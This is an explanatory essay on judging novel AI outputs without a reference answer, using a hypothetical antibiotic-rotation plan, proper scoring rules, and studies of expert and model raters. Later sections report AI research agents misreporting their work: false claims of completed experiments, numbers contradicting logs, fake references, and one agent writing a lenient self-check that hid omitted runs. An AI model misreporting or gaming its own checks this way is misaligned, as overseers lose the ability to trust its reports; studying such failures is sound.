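# Judging novel AI outputs when there is no ground truth to check against

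## What it means to judge an output without a reference answer

Evaluating an AI system usually means comparing its outputs with answers that someone already has. To test a fraud detector, for example, a bank asks analysts to label past transactions, runs the detector on them and counts the disagreements. The labels stand in for the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual outcome. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes where this method fails. The system may outperform the experts who would write the labels, and an open-ended task can have so many acceptable responses that nobody could list them. Checking an output may also take nearly as much work as producing it. To find out whether a coherent summary of a book is accurate, a reviewer may have to read the book.

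AI systems now produce novel outputs, meaning research proposals, strategies and plans that nobody anticipated and that have no reference answer. A person or model, called the judge, still has to decide whether to accept each one.

In a hypothetical case, an AI system proposes that a hospital network rotate its antibiotics to reduce infections with resistant bacteria. Every ward would change its standard drug at fixed intervals, on a schedule nobody has tried, so that bacteria never face one drug long enough to adapt to it. But the schedule could bring into regular use a drug that doctors reserve for infections nothing else cures, and bacteria could become resistant to that drug too. The network's infection committee must decide whether to approve the proposal.

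### Four reasons why the truth is missing

Sometimes a correct answer exists but no available judge knows it. A chess position has a definite value under perfect play, but for most positions no person can state it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess partly for this reason. Spectators can see who won a game, but they cannot confirm the value an engine gives to a single position. The antibiotic plan also depends on facts like this. There is a definite answer to whether the bacteria now on the wards carry a gene that makes them resistant to two of the scheduled drugs at once, but the committee cannot know it if no laboratory has tested for the gene.

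When someone makes a forecast, the correct answer does not exist yet. Next year's resistant infections have not happened, so anyone who wants to measure how accurately a forecaster predicted their number has to wait for resolution, when the answer becomes known.

Waiting does not reveal a counterfactual outcome. A court that jails a suspect never finds out whether he would have reoffended if released, an example Fluri and colleagues also use. Whether the committee adopts the rotation or turns it down, nobody will observe the infections that the other choice would have produced. A randomised trial across many hospitals can estimate the average difference, which is often enough for a decision, but it cannot show what the other choice would have done in this network.

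In other cases, experts disagree on what would count as success. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that policies on social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false", because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. If the rotation reduces deaths this year but leaves the last-line drug less effective in ten years, one specialist may call it a success and another a failure. More data would not settle that disagreement. Rittel and Webber probably overstate the point for a case like this one, since specialists who disagree about the best schedule would still agree to reject one that raised both deaths and resistance.

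Most real plans involve a mix of unknown facts, future facts and disputes about aims, which are worth separating because their remedies differ. A laboratory test can supply an unknown fact and waiting can supply a future one, but a dispute about aims needs a decision about aims. The distinction also limits what a formal method can assume. Fluri and colleagues define their framework for cases where the truth is unknown but exists, which fits chess and forecasting better than legal decisions, where people may disagree about what is fair.

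### Why novelty is not the obstacle

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. Nobody had a reference proof to compare it with. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

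The next day the people who use and develop Lean certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly that statement. And several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check at the University of Waterloo in which all 175,187 files passed. He could establish that the proof was correct while his own guide for human readers, a 265-page draft, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

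This worked because each step of a formal proof either follows from earlier ones by fixed rules or does not, and a program can check which. People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. A short piece of code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so the statement is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³) and no proof of it could compile. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more misleading, because it can have a valid proof. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result (OpenAI never claimed that it did).

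The hospital committee has the same problem, but no expert has vetted a formal statement of "this schedule is good", and there are no fixed rules for checking whether each step from the evidence to the recommendation holds.

### Fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy. For example, nearly anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use.

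A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues' main example is the overall safety assessment of a new AI agent, which estimates the probability that the agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). Researchers cannot put the agent where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they test substitutes, such as its honesty in staged situations. They then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about whether the agent is scheming.

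Systematic error needs different treatment from random error. Adding reviewers improves their average judgment when their errors are random, but if they share a mistaken assumption, it increases confidence without improving accuracy. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson and Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea at little risk. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that mistakes in safety assessments can be corrected the same way, since an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. They add that the errors left after training on human approval are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

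The antibiotic plan is certainly fuzzy. It may also be hard to supervise, depending on how doctors judge such plans. There is some reason to worry, because a doctor sees her own patients recover but not the resistance that turns up in another hospital three years later.

### Refuting, confirming and the two errors

A judge can often reject an output without knowing the right answer. The software-testing site DevelopSense includes a remark to this effect by the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, and gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72. That result is wrong whatever the true value is, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Failing a necessary condition is enough to reject an output, but an output that passes may still be bad in other ways. OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included three that it later retracted because of a sign error, which nothing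 else in those papers could make up for.

In the hospital case, suppose the schedule switches from one drug to another, but the same gene makes bacteria resistant to both. The switch then doesn't change the selective pressure on the bacteria, so the main argument for rotating drugs fails. If the plan passes twenty tests for defects like this one, the committee has learned that those twenty defects are absent.

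The asymmetry is weaker on fuzzy tasks than in mathematics, because somebody has to decide whether a flaw is fatal. A wrong dose in one line of the schedule is a reason to correct that line, not to reject the whole schedule. The check itself may also be mistaken. Software testers use the word "oracle" for whatever tells them if a program passed, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats oracles as fallible aids that can lead the tester to believe that a faulty program passed or that a sound one failed. For a judge of novel outputs, the equivalent mistakes are false acceptance (accepting a bad or harmful output) and false rejection (turning down a good one).

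With the same evidence, a stricter judge makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Only better evidence reduces both. The two errors also rarely do equal harm. Wrongly accepting the rotation plan could mean losing the last-line drug permanently. Wrongly rejecting it would let patients catch infections it would have prevented, but no record would show that those infections were preventable. A committee that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore tend to become too cautious.

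### "Is it good?" and "is it safe?"

Whether the rotation would cut resistant infections is a separate question from whether acting on it could do serious harm. A schedule that very probably saves lives may still carry a small chance of making the last-line drug ineffective. A one-month rotation among common, interchangeable drugs might achieve nothing and hurt nobody. A committee can sometimes establish that a trial would be safe without knowing whether the plan would work.

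The two questions also conflict in how to gather evidence. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly, but a failure can kill the patient. An experiment in a petri dish endangers nobody but may not show what happens in a human body. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) raises the same difficulty about AI agents. Leike would not want to find out whether an agent's actions harm a person by letting the agent carry them out.

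The hospital network could test the proposal in a computer simulation, on a single ward, or on every ward at once. A year-long trial on one ward could give decent evidence that infections fall. It would give much weaker evidence about the last-line drug, because resistance can take years to spread between hospitals and a rare disaster most likely won't occur in a small trial.

### Scoring a judge who reports a probability

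When the truth is uncertain, a judge can report a probability instead of a yes or no, and someone can score the report once the answer is known. But some natural-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, reporting this honestly earns her 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, while reporting that sun is certain earns her 0.7.

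A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because the forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by reporting dishonestly. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the reported probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −log of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both scores as defined here, but some authors flip the sign.

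Suppose a committee member believes there is a 60% chance that resistant infections will fall within a year if the network adopts the schedule. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) work through the case of a 60% belief in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. An honest report of 0.6 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. Reporting 0.65 instead raises the expected penalty to 0.2425. The table adds the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), the plain distance between p and o, and a report of complete certainty.

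| Reported probability (true belief 0.60) | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected distance between p and o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2400 | 0.673 | 0.48 |
| 0.65 | 0.2425 | 0.678 | 0.47 |
| 1.00 | 0.4000 | infinite | 0.40 |

Exaggerating improves the forecaster's expected score under plain distance but worsens it under the two proper rules. For the Brier score, this is because the expected penalty for reporting p when the true belief is q equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports q.

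The proper scoring rules differ most at the extremes. A Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to an event that happens approaches zero. Engineers sometimes cap the logarithmic penalty for convenience. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, proves that treating every probability below 0.001 as 0.001 breaks the guarantee that honest reports get the best expected score. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of losing the last-line drug at 1 in 2,000 can then expect a better score by reporting zero. This makes the cap a poor choice for a judge whose main worry is a rare catastrophe.

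A proper scoring rule also can't make an honest forecaster better informed. A committee member who has no idea and sincerely reports 0.5 every time gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 on each question. Both formulas need a value for o. The infection count will supply one within a year if the network adopts the schedule, but if the committee turns the schedule down, the forecast for it can never be scored.

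## Asking experts and models to rate the output

The hospital committee's simplest option is to ask a few specialists to each rate the rotation schedule. They read it, usually with a rubric (written instructions on what each score means), and give it a score, or state a preference if they are comparing two plans. Academic peer review works this way, and AI developers use the same method with models as the raters. A rating takes minutes or hours, and nobody has to try the plan first, so a slower or more expensive method is only worth using if it improves on ratings.

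### Ratings before and after the work

In an earlier study at Stanford, expert reviewers rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts, without knowing who had written them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether such ratings hold up once somebody does the research. They had 43 researchers choose preferred topics, then randomly assigned each one an idea from those topics. An AI agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. Participants spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper, without knowing whether their idea came from the AI or a human. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

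Another 58 experts, also unaware of the source, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. They used nearly the same form as the reviewers who had read only the ideas. All scores run from 1 to 10.

| Score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
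| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished papers. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The overall score of human ideas also fell, by 0.63 points, probably because reviewers hold a finished paper to a stricter standard than a proposal. But that standard applied to both groups, so it can't explain why the overall score of AI ideas fell 1.35 points more.

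The study shows that readers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it does not establish that the AI ideas were worse in the end. With each idea as one data point, none of the differences between the final scores is statistically significant. Differences in excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score become significant if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

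The first ratings were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would score better later. The correlation between first and later overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. The AI ideas first rated most exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the other AI ideas later (−0.32). These samples are small, and a correlation of −0.09 across 24 ideas is compatible with a true value from about −0.48 to 0.32, so the first ratings may carry some information, though probably not much.

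Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, using a benchmark in which AI agents implement new methods for machine-learning competitions. The methods' novelty ratings had a correlation of −0.06 with their measured effectiveness. They point out that the novelty ratings may still be accurate, since an original method can perform badly.

### What the readers had missed

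Many readers of the proposals had assumed the experiments would work. One wrote that an idea could make a solid paper, but this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Once there were results, almost every reviewer took them into account. For example, a method called Empathetic Cascading Networks did hardly better than a basic prompt asking the model for empathy. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual metrics and heavy computing requirements, which the proposal readers had almost entirely overlooked.

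Other problems appeared when someone tried to carry out the ideas. One AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist. Another named two datasets that lacked the social information its experiments needed. Six AI ideas proposed studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. A reader had praised one of these ideas because a study with native speakers "could be a major contribution". But when Si and colleagues left out all six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

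A reader could have caught some of these flaws in advance. A quick search would have shown that the dataset didn't exist, but nobody could have known the size of the improvement without running the experiment. Likewise, the specialists reading the antibiotic schedule can ask the pharmacy whether it can supply every drug on the changeover dates, but they can't know which infections patients will have next year.

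The study is also limited to one model, which is now old, and to prompting techniques for language processing that one person could test within three months. Its final scores are still expert opinions, although the experts saw results before scoring.

Some evidence suggests that newer models have the same weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that scores AI proposals by how closely they match later publications, includes a blinded expert review of proposals from recent models. The experts rated the AI proposals below papers that researchers published in 2026, with the largest gap in expected success and the smallest in presentation. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the published papers came from completed projects.

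### How far experts agree

If two specialists give the schedule very different scores, at least one of them is a poor guide to its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experts agree about AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

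Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so that nobody could raise the agreement rate by persuading a partner. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

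After discussion, agreement rose only among strongly confident judgements. Part of that rise could be chance, because there were few such judgements (76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after).

Recordings of the discussions suggest why talking helps in some cases and not in others. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can clear up all of these. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and it would take an experiment to settle those. A further 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is a disagreement about aims that can remain even when two people fully understand each other.

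The confidence filter removes many judgements from researchers who were guessing or working outside their specialty. Baig and colleagues also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points. Among confident judgements on proposals for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. To get more pairs, they added comparisons between proposals for different questions and let each proposal appear at most ten times.

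The TASTE benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, with human agreement estimated at 77%. Often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate is based on drawing an outside score for each proposal and checking which was higher. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

These figures cover only the clear cases. Experts were strongly confident in fewer than one in five of the comparisons they made after discussion, and the score-gap requirement then removed more. Benchmark designers can drop a pair when nobody is sure, but the hospital committee still has to judge the rotation plan. Experts are probably also least sure about the proposals that differ most from anything they have seen, and those are the ones a judge of novel outputs most needs help with.

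Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from chance. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their labels, while the models couldn't. One author agreed that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

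The way the proposals were made may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote many more candidates than the researchers saw, and repeated rounds of model grading removed the weaker ones. A model had rated all the surviving proposals highly, so the differences between them may be mostly ones that models have trouble detecting.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Experts who disagree about whether a plan is good may still agree about whether an objection to it is good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) applies this idea to questions in philosophy and AI safety. For example, philosophers still disagree about whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, but both sides recognise many of the same arguments as important. The dataset, LMCA, pairs short texts defending a position with critiques of them. Experts score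 each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, including centrality (how much the position depends on the point under attack), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness and clarity, and then give an overall rating.

One text in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since anyone who calls all her beliefs true also endorses her moral beliefs. The same experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first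 critique 0.9. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thinking.

The hospital committee could work in the same way. Suppose someone objects that one gene protects bacteria against two consecutive drugs in the schedule. A specialist who likes the plan and one who dislikes it could both rate the objection as central, and as strong if the gene is common. The committee would still need a way to turn the rated arguments into a decision.

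By August 2026, LMCA contained 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests into a single score. LMCA counts for 60%, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory for 20%, and ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent with each other, for the remaining 20%. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6.

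The realistic maximum score is about 91, because even an ideal judge could not predict the random variation in human ratings. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that such a judge would score about 85 on LMCA. With full marks on the other two tests, its weighted total would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether one set is higher overall. A model that rated every argument 0.2 too high could therefore still get a perfect score, but someone who used its ratings with a fixed cut-off would accept too many arguments.

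LMCA also depends heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the arguments, though four to six people independently rated a subset of about 50 and spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Raters could not see who had written a critique, but they could often guess. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising the style.

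### When results can be measured

Models look much better when their work can be scored without a judge. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, each scored by a program. The model being tested proposes an experiment, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the report and decides what to try next. The tested model can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt on each task is the baseline.

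The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was near chance on TASTE, but on four of the TasteVal tasks it had a multiplier of 1.12, about level with the best human attempts. The two results are compatible because a model can correct a poor choice in TasteVal after seeing the score, while in TASTE it has to predict what experts will prefer without trying anything first.

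Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the visible score matters by hiding the scoring method on those four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The experts in the baseline could see their scores, so the multiplier would probably be higher than 0.54 if the model were compared with experts who couldn't.

TasteVal is weaker evidence about novel outputs than its headline number makes it seem. Its tasks were designed to be easy to score, and the model does not choose which problem to work on. A model classified 540 final submissions and found none with a structural component not already in the literature. Models were also worse than the strongest experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Those experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude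 Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

### How model judges go wrong

A laboratory whose AI system produces thousands of proposals can't have experts read them all, so a model will often read them first. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in that role. They extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from 1,099 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and asked the models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. They compared the models' answers with the soundness scores from the conference's reviewers, leaving out papers on which reviewers disagreed or gave middling scores.

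On average, the models accepted 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, they accepted only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but just 36.2% of the sound ones. The average model became stricter but no better at telling the two kinds apart, as the gap between its acceptance rates fell from 18 percentage points to 16. Individual models reacted very differently. Claude Opus 4.6 improved under the strict instructions, while GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

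Neither setting works well as a filter for a laboratory with few good proposals. If 100 out of 1,000 proposals are sound, the average model with the standard instructions would accept 92 of those and 666 of the others, so about 12% of the accepted proposals would be sound. With the strict instructions, it would accept 36 sound proposals and 179 unsound ones, which raises the share to 17% but rejects nearly two thirds of the sound proposals.

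The conference reviewers had read whole papers, so some of their low scores may reflect problems not visible in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. Measured against these labels, the models still accepted 64.8% of the unsound proposals. Only one expert judged each proposal, and given how little the TASTE researchers agreed at first, some of the models' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels, though it seems unlikely that most are.

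Features unrelated to quality also affect model judges. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. They averaged over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for the first or second position, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the rubric told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose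 by 17 points.

A model may also favour its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, such as planning research projects, on which the group holds models to the standard it expects of people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees. On tasks like these, a model that favoured its own output would often choose it over better human work.

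This matters most if the hospital asks one model both to write a rotation plan and to compare it with a plan by the hospital's doctors. TASTE cannot detect the problem, because a single model wrote every proposal in it.

### Agreement and correctness

TASTE and LMCA both score a model by how well it matches experts, because there is nothing else to match. How good a substitute this is depends on the kind of errors the experts make. A simple way to see this is to write an expert's rating as

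R = q + b + e,

where q is the true quality of the output, b is an error that all the experts share, and e is an error particular to one expert. Discussion, clearer rubrics and larger panels can all reduce the effect of e. None of them has to reduce b, and comparing experts with each other can't reveal it.

Suppose q, b and e vary independently across outputs, q and b have the same variance, and e has half as much. The ratings of two experts then have a correlation of 0.8, which most people would call good agreement. But even the average rating of a very large panel has a correlation of only 0.71 with true quality. A model that had learned the shared error would match that panel perfectly, while a model that rated every output at its true quality would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the panel. Developers who chose the model that agreed more with the experts would therefore choose the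 less accurate one.

Something like this seems to have happened in the ideation–execution study. The average effectiveness score for the AI ideas fell by almost two points once results were available, because the readers had erred in the same direction. Random errors would mostly have cancelled out in the average. A confidence filter would not necessarily have helped, since people who share an assumption can all be confident about it.

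Agreement on one property is also weak evidence about another. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of AI systems that write literature surveys, in which one system got a higher rating for content than a rival (4.42 against 4.20 out of 5). But when a model tried to answer specific questions using only the surveys, the first system scored lower (1.97 against 3.19 out of 10). They also cite work showing that a judge can agree with experts about which system is better on average while agreeing much less about individual answers. The hospital committee has only one plan to judge, so it needs a judge that agrees with experts about individual answers.

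The committee should also ask about harm separately, since neither the review form in Si and colleagues' study nor the TASTE scoring scheme has a score for it. A rating of 7 out of 10 for the schedule would not show whether the specialist thinks the last-line drug is at risk. If all the specialists are ward doctors, they could all wrongly agree that the risk is low, because none of them sees the resistance that appears elsewhere.

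## Checking necessary conditions and the record of the work

The specialists on the hospital committee may not know whether the rotation plan would work, but they can tell whether it breaks a rule that every acceptable plan must follow. An expert can list these necessary conditions, preferably before seeing the output, because someone who has just read a persuasive plan may choose conditions it happens to meet. A second check compares the output with the record of the work behind it, such as the code, logs and data for a research paper, or the studies and infection figures cited in the rotation plan.

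Both checks need precise wording. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a format in which a researcher states each claim, its scope and what would disprove it, then adds a test that a program can run. "The rotation is safe" is too vague for such a test, but a pharmacy could easily test "no ward uses more of the last-line drug than it did last year".

### Scientists' conditions for research nobody had done

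*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) applied both checks to open research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. To their knowledge, nobody had published these follow-ups, and they thought each would be publishable if done well. One was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. The scientists also described what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 expanded what they provided into task descriptions and lists of conditions, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits.

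The conditions fall into three groups. Integrity conditions require honesty about the work; for example, every number in the paper must trace to a log. Completeness conditions require certain files. Sufficiency conditions set the scientist's own standard for success, which in one materials-science task was to match an older method's accuracy with at most half the training data.

Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on all 15 problems. They had internet access and no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if their work was unfinished. The agents could read all of the scientists' conditions in advance. GPT-6 Astra then graded each submission four times, condition by condition.

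| Agent | Papers meeting every integrity condition (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Completeness and sufficiency conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 80% |
| Six other agents | 0 | 54–67% | 44–71% |

None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Some of the other failures were clerical. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions, but a missing file does not make a result false. However, 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets, and none met every sufficiency condition.

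### What went wrong in the papers

The most common integrity failure, found in 90 submissions, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 contained false claims of completed work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the grader's notes. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine.

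Some agents were misled by their own checks. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completeness check that used the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 submissions by hand and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

Outright invention seems to have been less common than misattributing real results. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions, they found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method.

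Simply searching the files for a number from the paper is nearly useless as a check, since it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label beside it in the files. Of the 85 results the program certified, human labellers could trace 78 to the right source. They could also trace most of the results it did not certify, so a judge should treat a missing certificate as a reason to look further, not as a refutation.

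### How reliable the graders were

To test the grading, Lee and colleagues asked scientists who wrote the original papers to read three AI-written follow-ups each, without knowing which agent had written them. The grader agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal. The conditions covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses that the scientists would have raised as reviewers, and the grader agreed with them on 83% of those. For criticisms of scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64%. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method, but the grader had rated the same discussion as substantive.

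This comparison starts from faults that the scientists noticed, so it doesn't measure how often the grader fails a paper for something a scientist would dismiss. Such errors matter a great deal when a paper must meet every condition. Each submission had about 79 graded conditions, so if the grader wrongly failed 2% of them at random, a perfect paper would pass them all only about one time in five (0.98⁷⁹ ≈ 0.20). Taking the majority of four gradings reduces only these random errors.

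The results also depend on which model does the grading. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions, and it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Nobody has established which grader is closer to an expert. Still, Opus 5.5 failed 18 of the 30, even though the sample deliberately included papers that had passed. The finding that most of these papers misreport the work therefore seems well supported, but the exact figure of 114 is not. GPT-6 Astra was also grading its own papers, but Opus 5.5 gave the OpenAI agents the lowest failure rates too.

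### Reading the paper and reading the files

A paper can be polished even when the record of the work behind it is poor. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced ResearchArena, in which three AI agents wrote 117 computer-science papers. One automated reviewer saw only the papers, while three other automated reviewers could also open the code and logs. The researchers then inspected every paper and its files themselves.

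| Agent | Score from paper alone (0–10) | Score with files | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with fake references | Papers with too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

When reviewers saw only the papers, Claude Code scored about the same as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (5.42). When they could also see the files, its lead over Codex almost disappeared. Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

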